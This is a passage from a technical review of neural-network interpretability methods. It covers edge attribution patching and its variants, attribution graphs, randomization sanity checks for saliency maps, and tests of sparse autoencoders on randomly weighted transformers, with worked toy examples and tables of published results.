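Both results can hold because recovering a circuit only requires the right edges to rank highest, whereas R-squared depends on the sizes of the scores. Suppose the true effects of six edges are 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the estimates are 1, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0. R-squared is 0.09, but the two edges with nonzero effects still have the two highest scores. On the IOI task, only six edges from outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

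Recovering a known circuit is also a lenient test. Syed and colleagues concede that circuits found by hand are imperfect, and Hanna and colleagues show that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known one and still not work. For subject–verb agreement, they took the 100 or 200 edges that EAP scored highest and discarded any parts not connected to both the input and the output, which left nothing. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block. Missing one such edge hardly changes the overlap but can stop the whole circuit from working.

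Syed and colleagues suggest filtering edges with EAP and then running ACDC on those that remain. This combination did better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

### When the gradient is zero

Attribution patching can also underestimate a change, as the OR network shows. Suppose x1 and x2 are the two numbers in one component's activation, and a researcher patches them from (1, 1) to (0, 0). The output falls from 1 to 0, so the true change is −1. But the gradient at (1, 1) is 0 for both numbers, which is also why gradient times input failed there, so attribution patching estimates a change of 0.

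Hanna and colleagues borrowed the cure, integrated gradients, and called the new method EAP-IG:

EAP-IG score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input of v) at blend k

Blend k lies a fraction k/m of the way from the corrupted prompt to the original, with k running from 1 to m. The method blends the prompts' embeddings because the text itself can't be blended. Hanna and colleagues use five steps. In the OR network, the blends are then (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4), and so on up to (1, 1). The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so it averages 0.4. Each of the two inputs contributes −0.4, which makes the estimate −0.8. Over the full integral, the gradient averages 0.5, which gives the true answer, −1.

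Splitting the change by edges shows more of what is going on. The edges from x2 have the same scores as those from x1.

| Patched | EAP | EAP-IG, five steps | EAP-IG, full integral | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| x1 → h2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All four edges | 0 | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |

EAP correctly predicts the effect of changing each edge on its own, while EAP-IG is wrong about the edges into h2. EAP is wrong only when the edges change together, because the two edges into h2 then lower its input to −1, where the ReLU outputs 0.

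Something similar may happen in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's errors on individual edges were not consistently smaller than EAP's. However, EAP-IG's scores correlated better with true patching (above 0.8 on every task), and it was better at identifying the top 50 or so edges. Testing a circuit means corrupting almost all the other edges at once, so estimating the joint effect accurately may matter more than estimating each edge's effect.

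Path averaging also lets EAP-IG measure the output with KL divergence, which is how far the patched model's predictions are from the original's. Many researchers use this measure because it works for any task. On the original prompt the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so all the gradients are zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this problem by using gradients at the blended prompts, which are not zero.

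### The test on six tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and true patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They gave every edge outside the circuit its activation from the corrupted prompt and measured how much of the original performance remained. On their scale, 0 is the performance on corrupted prompts and 1 is the whole model's performance. They wanted circuits with 1–2% of the edges (roughly 325 to 650) that recovered at least 85% of performance.

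| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | The "Mary and John" sentences | True patching soon passes 0.8, but EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | True patching is slightly better up to 500 edges |
| Greater-than | "from the year 1741 to the year 17" → 42 or higher | EAP-IG beats EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | EAP-IG beats EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
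| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | EAP fails completely until it has 1,000 edges |
| Category names | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | With 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence recovers everything and EAP about half |

EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task, but it did not make true patching unnecessary. On each task, the smallest circuit that reached 85% came from either true patching or EAP-IG with KL divergence. The large gap on indirect object identification appeared only when the metric was logit difference.

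The success on category names is less impressive than it looks, because the circuit has 2,000 edges, which is 6% of the total and well over the target. It also outperformed the circuits from true patching, but Hanna and colleagues suspect this is because it left out heads that lower performance. Omitting those heads improves the score but gives a less accurate picture of the model.

### Relevance patching

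Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, borrowed from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead. Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the difference in activations but replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ from LRP's backward pass:

RelP score = (z′ − z) · ρ

RelP's coefficient differs from the gradient mainly in what it holds constant. RelP fixes the number that LayerNorm divides by. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, and RelP fixes that factor too. The factor equals the neuron's output divided by its input, which is the average slope between zero and the current input. RelP therefore does some averaging inside each neuron without extra passes through the model.

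This wouldn't help with the OR network. For a plain ReLU, output divided by input is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, just like the slope, so RelP's estimate for the patch from (1, 1) to (0, 0) is also 0.

RelP did much better than attribution patching in real transformers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues calculated how strongly each method's scores correlated with those from true patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. Each cell lists the correlation for attribution patching first, then for RelP.

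| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Across the eight models tested, RelP's scores correlated better with the true effects than attribution patching's did in 23 of 24 comparisons. In GPT-2 large, attribution patching's scores for MLP outputs were unrelated to the true effects. But RelP's correlations were lowest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, and researchers most need a substitute for activation patching in large models.

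The choice of estimate also affects the scores. When Li and Subramani scored the same components on the same examples with EAP-IG and RelP, the rank correlation averaged only 0.36. Two good estimates of the same quantity would agree more closely, so at least one of them was probably poor on those models. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up more than 93% of the circuits from EAP-IG. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, offers gradient methods alongside slower ones such as ACDC so that users can check one method's circuit against another's.

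### Sparse feature circuits

Attribution patching can score any activation that has a gradient, including an SAE's latents. Samuel Marks and colleagues used this in 2024 to build sparse feature circuits, whose nodes are latents instead of heads or neurons. Write a layer's activations a as the SAE's reconstruction plus its error ε:

a = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + b + ε

where zᵢ is the activation of latent i, dᵢ is its direction and b is a constant. Keeping ε in the sum leaves the model's output unchanged. By the chain rule, the first-order estimate for patching one latent is

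(z′ᵢ − zᵢ) × (dᵢ · ∂L/∂a)

The error ε gets a score of its own. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients where they wanted more accuracy.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the approach on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. About 100 latents accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. RelP's circuits worked about as well as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and took a fraction of the computation to find.

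The comparison favours latents, but the 100 latents did not account for the performance on their own. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely damaged performance, so an important part of the computation passed through numbers that no latent describes. The evaluation also followed Marks and colleagues in leaving out the first third of each circuit, on the grounds that early components mostly respond to particular words.

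### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs handle the network's curvature differently, by replacing the network with a model in which gradients are exact. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder predicts the MLP blocks' outputs from their inputs. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

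Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model, a surrogate that keeps the original's attention heads. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million latents, and with it the replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original's 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues measured this only on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes both easy tokens and the original's mistakes.

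A local replacement model, built to study a particular prompt, has two further changes. It freezes the attention patterns and LayerNorm's divisors at their values in the original run, and it adds error nodes that correct the transcoder's errors. These changes guarantee that the local model's output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

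With these parts frozen, everything between one latent and the next is linear. The graph's edge from latent s to a later latent t is

edge = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the derivative of t's input with respect to aₛ. This is gradient times input with a baseline of zero. In a linear model it has no approximation error, and the edges into t add up to t's input. The risk of error has moved from the gradient to the surrogate.

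One graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One path finds that 6 + 9 ends in 5, another estimates that the total is near 92, and together they give 95. To test this in the original model, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the latents for the final 6. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the latents for the final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

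More systematic checks also gave mixed results. The influence of one latent on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but became less similar over further layers.

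Because attention is frozen, the graphs show what information moves between tokens but not why the model moves it. For example, the 18-layer model produces "DAG" when asked to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with the first N already given. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word influences the output mainly by changing where the model attends. Their interventions on this prompt also kept attention fixed, so they couldn't have revealed such an effect.

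The transcoder can also make the computation look simpler than it is. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to…", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to latents in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model strengthens the idea of Copenhagen layer by layer, the graph omits this. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) rightly claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output.

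### Doing without the corrupted prompt

EAP, EAP-IG and RelP all need a corrupted prompt, which serves as the baseline does in input attribution and causes similar problems. It should differ from the original only in the respect that matters for the task and match it in everything else, including length. Such pairs are easy to write for "Mary and John" sentences but hard for open-ended tasks. Different pairs can also lead to different circuits.

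Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, proposed finding circuits without one. Their method, spectral circuit analysis, uses gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations:

1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts, and average the gradients over the paraphrases so that the effects of wording tend to cancel.
2. For the attention heads in each layer, and separately for the MLP weights, find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these gradients (a singular value decomposition).
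3. Score each head or MLP weight matrix by its share of those directions, multiplied by how consistently the gradients of its group point the same way.

On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the rankings were about as good as those of EAP and its variants, and sometimes better. The top ten heads for indirect object identification all belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, and EAP-IG did equally well. Ranking by the size of the same gradients alone, or by their consistency alone, worked much worse.

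These scores are closer to measures of sensitivity than of contribution, since they start from how the loss would respond to small changes in the weights. They don't estimate the effect of any patch. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore call the directions they find interpretive lenses, not guaranteed causes, and they still needed corrupted prompts to test the circuits. Both models are very small, and the method is untested on models with billions of parameters.

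### One table for three kinds of attribution

So many borrowings suggest a common scheme, and Zhang and colleagues proposed one in 2025. It covers input attribution, component attribution and data attribution, which scores each training example by how much it contributed to an output. A shortened version of their table looks like this:

| Technique | Inputs | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
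| Remove or replace | Occlusion | Retraining without one example | Path patching, ACDC |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Learn what to mask | L2X | None | Subnetwork pruning |
| First-order gradient | Gradient times input, Grad-CAM | Similarity of gradients | Attribution patching, EAP |
| Second-order gradient | Integrated Hessians | Influence functions | None |
| Follow a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
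| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Zhang and colleagues treat the table's empty cells as suggestions for research. Second-order gradients, for example, measure how the effect of one change depends on another. They might help analyze network components that matter only in combination, though no entry uses them for this.

The table's row for paths groups together different kinds of path, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Integrated gradients follow a line between two inputs, TracIn follows the model through its training, and path patching follows a route through the network. The table leaves out EAP-IG, which is a closer internal counterpart to integrated gradients than path patching is. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't fit the scheme. An SAE supplies candidate units to score, which none of the techniques in the table does.

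### Location and function

Component scores can distinguish networks that input scores cannot. When the input changes from (1, 1) to (0, 0), attribution patching gives −2 for h1 and 1 for h2 in the first OR network. In the second, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), it gives −1 for the only hidden neuron. The two networks give the same output for all non-negative inputs, but the scores show that the first network's output depends on two opposing parts and the second's on one.

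What each part computes is another matter. The formula uses a component's activation on two prompts and the gradient of the output with respect to it, so it can't show how the component responds to any third prompt. Consider three neurons, each with a weight of 1 to the output:

- ReLU(x1), which copies one input
- ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which computes AND on binary inputs
- ReLU((x1 + x2)/2), which takes the average

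All three go from 1 to 0 when the input changes from (1, 1) to (0, 0), so all three score −1.

Researchers have to work out what a latent does by other means. Ameisen and colleagues label latents by hand, based on the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and the latents they connect to. This labelling takes judgement. For example, in a graph of how the model knows that Michael Jordan plays basketball, one of the latents grouped under Jordan's name responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

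Even if the circuits for two tasks share many nodes, the model may not handle the tasks in the same way. Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for category names and for capitals had a node overlap of 0.58, where 1 means identical. The category circuit recovered 61% of performance on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains some of the difference.

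Knowing which components cause a behaviour might still help with editing a model, for example to correct a factual error. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses EAP-IG to find the circuit for its method of editing knowledge. But Li and Subramani cite a 2023 paper by Peter Hase and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, as evidence that this knowledge doesn't straightforwardly show where to edit. One reason may be that, in Li and Subramani's own results, the components that matter for one task often matter for many others, so editing them may have side effects.

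Even in the OR network, the highest-scoring neuron can be the wrong one to edit. Suppose someone wants the network to count how many of its inputs are 1, so that (1, 1) gives 2 and the other three binary inputs give the same outputs as before. The highest-scoring neuron is h1. Increasing its weight to the output by 50% gives 2 at (1, 1), but also raises the output for (0, 1) and (1, 0) to 1.5. Disconnecting h2, which has the smaller score, gives the right output for all four inputs.

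## Randomization tests of saliency maps

Researchers can check an attribution-patching score by patching the component and measuring the true effect. A saliency map is harder to check, because nobody knows what the correct map looks like, and covering the highlighted pixels produces images unlike any in the training data. Users therefore tend to judge maps by eye, and a map that traces the outline of a dog looks convincing whether or not the network relied on the outline.

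Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a check that doesn't require knowing the correct map. The argument behind it has three steps:

1. An explanation used to debug a model has to depend on what the model learned. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier recognises cows by the grass needs a map that would look different if it didn't.
2. Replacing the weights with random numbers destroys what the model learned. Shuffling the training labels keeps the model from learning how images and labels are related in the first place.
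3. A map that stays the same after either change therefore can't serve that purpose.

Suppose someone randomly reassigned the diagnoses for a set of CT scans and retrained a model on them. If the saliency maps stayed the same, they did not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

### Randomizing weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues randomized weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they randomized the layer nearest the output, then the next layer down as well, and so on until the whole network was random. In independent randomization, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained. They used Inception v3, a deep classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and small fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over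 the image.

In the label test, the small networks were trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST with shuffled labels until they got more than 95% of the training examples right. The networks could only memorise these labels, so they did no better than chance on new images.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps before and after with four measures:

- the rank correlation of the pixels' scores, with their signs
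- the rank correlation of the scores' absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of the edges in each map

All four came out near zero when they compared a gradient map with random noise.

| Method | After randomizing weights | After shuffling labels |
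|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Highlighted areas become more disconnected |
| Guided Backpropagation | Map barely changes | Map changes, but still covers most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Object stays visible, but the signed rank correlation falls to about zero | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |

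Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also barely changed when the weights were random. Another test used X-rays from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones. Guided Backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and one with completely random weights.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomization tests, and that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure, though. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided Backpropagation's did.

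Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained model or labels, yet its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. An object's edges often coincide with what seems relevant to its class, so a viewer can easily mistake these edges for an explanation.

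A network's architecture can produce this effect even with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter followed by a ReLU and sums the results. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform area, the same ReLUs are on around every pixel, so the gradient changes only where the image does.

### Why the object stays visible

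One simple model multiplies each pixel of an image by a weight and adds up the results. Its gradient is the list of weights. Gradient times input scores each pixel by multiplying its weight by its value. For a four-pixel image (0, 0, 1, 1), where 0 is black and 1 is white, the first two scores are zero whatever the weights are.

| Model | Weights (also the gradient) | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
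| Trained | (1, −2, 3, 2) | (0, 0, 3, 2) |
| Random | (2, 1, −1, −2) | (0, 0, −1, −2) |

Drawn in absolute values, both maps in the last column are dark on the left and bright on the right, like the image. Their rank correlation in absolute values is 0.78, the lowest that any nonzero weights on the last two pixels could give. Their signed rank correlation is −0.78, but reversing the sign of every random weight would make it +0.78. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, the signed correlation averages zero. The two measures differed in the same way in the results for Inception v3.

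Integrated gradients with a black baseline also give black pixels a score of zero in any network, because those pixels don't differ from the baseline. These zeros are correct, since a black pixel contributes nothing in either the trained or the randomized model. In a 2018 reply cited by Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly point out that integrated gradients pass the test if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. This answers the charge that the scores ignore the weights, but it doesn't help users whose software displays only absolute values, or who look no further than the outline of a digit.

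Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much multiplying by the input contributes to the similarity between saliency maps before and after randomization. They computed integrated gradients for an Inception network with and without the final multiplication by the input's difference from the baseline. Without this multiplication, the maps looked random from the third randomized layer on, and their structural similarity (SSIM) to the original maps was about half as high as with it. The signed rank correlation was near zero in both versions.

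They then repeated the test on BERT, a transformer they had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The explanations changed after randomization with or without the multiplication. Each token's score is a sum over the many numbers in its embedding, so positive and negative terms tend to cancel, and the embedding has no visible shape to preserve. Conclusions about images therefore don't necessarily apply to text.

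Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication. This helps check how much of a map comes from the input, but without the multiplication the scores measure average sensitivity rather than contribution.

### How Guided Backpropagation recovers the image

Guided Backpropagation never multiplies by the input, so its stable maps need another explanation. Nie, Zhang and Patel gave one in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), a few months before Adebayo and colleagues' paper. They proved that in a convolutional network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class is being explained.

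For example, suppose an image patch has two pixels, (1, 0), and there are four filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two respond positively to the patch, so the ReLU switches the other two off. The two active filters add up to (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness. With many random filters, Guided Backpropagation keeps only the active filters that raise the output, roughly half of them, and their sum still resembles the patch. The ordinary gradient also subtracts the active filters that lower the output, so the copies of the patch tend to cancel, leaving noise.

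The recovery works because each filter covers only a small patch of the image. For patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand filters are enough for an accurate copy. In a fully connected network, every neuron covers the whole image. Guided Backpropagation produced a worse picture in such a network than in a convolutional network with 64 filters, even though the fully connected network had 70,000 hidden neurons and a smaller image to recover.

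In a trained network, the recovery is only partial. The convolutional layers of VGG-16, another image classifier, filter out patches that lack the patterns they respond to, such as edges. Randomizing the fully connected layers after them made almost no difference to the map, even though those layers help determine the class. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

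Guided Backpropagation maps therefore depend on the weights of the early layers, which determine what gets filtered out, but very little on the weights of the layers that distinguish between classes.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that several other methods also ignore the later layers, including Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and popular variants of LRP that treat positive and negative contributions separately. (The version of LRP that equals gradient times input in ReLU networks is not among them.) Some of these methods pass back only positive relevance, which mixes at every layer until its starting point no longer matters. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron sends two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below and one third to the other. Relevance that starts as (1, 0) becomes (0.67, 0.33), then (0.56, 0.44),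 then (0.52, 0.48). Relevance that starts as (0, 1) becomes (0.48, 0.52) after three layers, which is nearly the same.

In VGG-16, one such variant of LRP gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a picture of both animals. DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value on a baseline input, passed the test. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, which prevents the convergence.

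### Confounding by the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that an explanation should depend on the model but argue that the choice of images biased the results. An MNIST image contains one digit on a black background. A trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network may also respond mostly to the digit because there is nothing else in the image. The two networks' saliency maps can then be similar even if the saliency method is perfectly sensitive to the model.

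They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained model learns and which images the experimenter uses, so a fair test has to consider several tasks for the same image x:

effect of training = Σₜ P(t | x) × [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)]

S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a model trained on task t, M′ is a random model, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image x. Adebayo and colleagues' test is the special case with only the usual task.

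Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks where a trained network should look somewhere that a random one wouldn't:

- Deciding whether the bottom half of a digit is missing.
- Identifying either the digit or an added shape in the same image. A separate network learned each task, with 99% accuracy.
- Classifying a pair of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only one of the two determines the label.

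On all three, the Guided Backpropagation maps for trained and random networks clearly differed. In the espresso example, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both halves.

This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. But the evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, so it doesn't show how reliably the method responds to training. The result also fits Nie and colleagues' account, since a network that learns to ignore baboons could filter them out in its convolutional layers. On an ordinary photograph of one object, a user still can't rely on the map to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

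### What survives randomization from the top

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two tests. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP do badly when experimenters randomize the weights. But when Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies, those methods identified the regions that mattered to the classifier better than the gradient or integrated gradients did. (Several members of the team had helped develop LRP.)

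They trace part of the conflict to noise. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that outputs pure noise therefore gets an almost perfect score. The gradients of deep ReLU networks are themselves noisy, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be noise that would differ anyway.

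Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. In the OR network, suppose an experimenter randomizes just the output weights:

y = v1h1 + v2h2

The network still treats x1 and x2 alike, so their scores at (1, 1) should still be equal. A map that shows only the scores' relative sizes therefore correctly stays the same.

In larger networks, three things can survive:

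- Irrelevance. If the lower layers don't respond to a feature, such as the smooth surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, whether trained or random.
- Skip connections. Networks such as ResNet-34 add a copy of a layer's input to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer, the 1,000 class logits remained clearly correlated with their original values, so a similar explanation was appropriate.
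- Large activations. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed a random neuron, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times every activation in the second. When the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. Strongly activated regions therefore tend to dominate the map either way.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be pass/fail, based on whether the map responds to randomization at all. Among methods that pass, a bigger change doesn't mean a better explanation.

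This is a convincing case against ranking methods by the size of the change, but the evidence that Guided Backpropagation is faithful is weaker. A method that recovers edges and textures may do well in a blurring test simply because classifiers need edges and textures. Guided Backpropagation also did no better than a random ranking in Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain test.

### Revised tests

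Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Their smooth version averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, to reduce the effect of noise in the maps. They also randomized layers from the bottom up, which removes the strong early activations first. Averaging made the maps of gradient-based methods look considerably more similar before and after randomization, but it barely affected Guided Backpropagation. On VGG-16, the largest gap between any two methods' SSIM scores shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34.

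Their efficient version doesn't compare two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex a map becomes when the whole network is random:

score = (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

H is the entropy of a histogram of the map's scores, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad on this measure, the reverse of the original ranking. No method was best across all the networks and datasets.

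The new ranking may also be biased. Nie and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation reproduces every fine detail of an image when applied to a VGG-16 with random weights, but filters out much of the image when applied to a trained one. Its maps may therefore become more complex after randomization because they show more of the image, without being more informative about the network's decision.

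Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the randomization tests by checking whether the results were stable under small disturbances and responded to large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the revised tests scored between 0.53 and 0.74 and the original test between 0.52 and 0.69, a modest improvement at best. The maps from every saliency method they examined, including Guided Backpropagation, changed at least somewhat under randomization, so every method passed the simple yes-or-no test.

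### Interpreting a pass or a failure

Failing a randomization test still rules out certain uses of a saliency method, as long as the user states which weights and images the test involved. If randomizing the last layers of a classifier leaves its map unchanged on ordinary photographs, the map can't reveal a fault in those layers on such photographs. It might still be useful for seeing which details the earlier layers filter out. Adebayo and colleagues argued that a user should reject a method when it doesn't respond to something the task depends on. Before rejecting it, the user also needs to check that the randomization changed the model's behaviour enough for a correct map to change.

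Passing a randomization test establishes much less than failing one. A method must be sensitive to the model's weights to be useful for debugging, but it can be sensitive to them and still describe the model incorrectly. Suppose a method gives each of the first three pixels the weight of the pixel to its right, and gives the fourth the weight of the first. Randomizing the weights changes this map as much as it changes the gradient, but every score is on the wrong pixel.

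### Later tests, including on transformers

The randomization test is now routine. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity and describes versions that randomize the whole network, single layers, or successive layers in either order. Some recent methods still clearly fail the test. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16 left the maps from a new method related to LRP almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of about 1.00.

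Several researchers have applied the test to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as tokens. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports, based on example images, that cascading randomization destroyed its attention-based maps for DeiT-small. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low rank correlations for the maps of a transformer designed to be easier to interpret.

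The result of a randomization test also depends on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a small vision transformer that produces its own explanation map. After complete randomization, the rank correlation between the patches in the new and original maps was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, when chance would give 0.10. Yet the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure. Smooth maps with no negative scores can have a high cosine similarity even if they highlight different places. Integrated gradients had the lowest cosine similarity of the methods compared, 0.628.

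*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares how randomization changes a saliency map with how it changes the calculation that produces the map. It treats a backward pass as a set of weighted routes from the output to the input, and measures how much those routes change. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the routes for one variant of LRP soon differed from the originals about as much as the routes of two completely random networks differ from each other. But when the whole network was randomized, the maps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, ignoring its sign, the highest of any method tested. Different routes can end at the same pixels, and a map adds up everything that arrives at each pixel, so a user who sees only the map can't tell that the calculation has changed.

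## Randomization tests of sparse autoencoders and circuits

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by randomizing the network and checking whether the map changed. Researchers have since applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Because an SAE is also a trained network, they can randomize either the transformer or the SAE. Training an SAE on a transformer with random weights shows how much of a good result depends on what the transformer learned. Keeping the trained transformer and fixing part of the SAE at random values shows how much depends on what the SAE learned.

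These comparisons are less direct than the ones for saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues could compare two maps of the same photograph pixel by pixel, but the latents of two SAEs don't come in matching pairs. Experimenters therefore mostly compare summary scores, which can be the same for two SAEs with completely different latents.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several layers of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

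- the trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the weights in each trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- a noise control, which is the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of a token's embedding every time the token appears

In the noise control, the model receives a different input each time the same word occurs, so a latent should have nothing consistent to detect.

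An SAE has too many latents for people to label by hand. Heap and colleagues therefore sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a description of each one from texts that activate it. The same model was then given examples with some tokens marked, and it judged from the description whether those tokens activate the latent. A score of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 is perfect.

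In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed activations from random models about as well as activations from trained ones. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that training produced the latents.

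The latents themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

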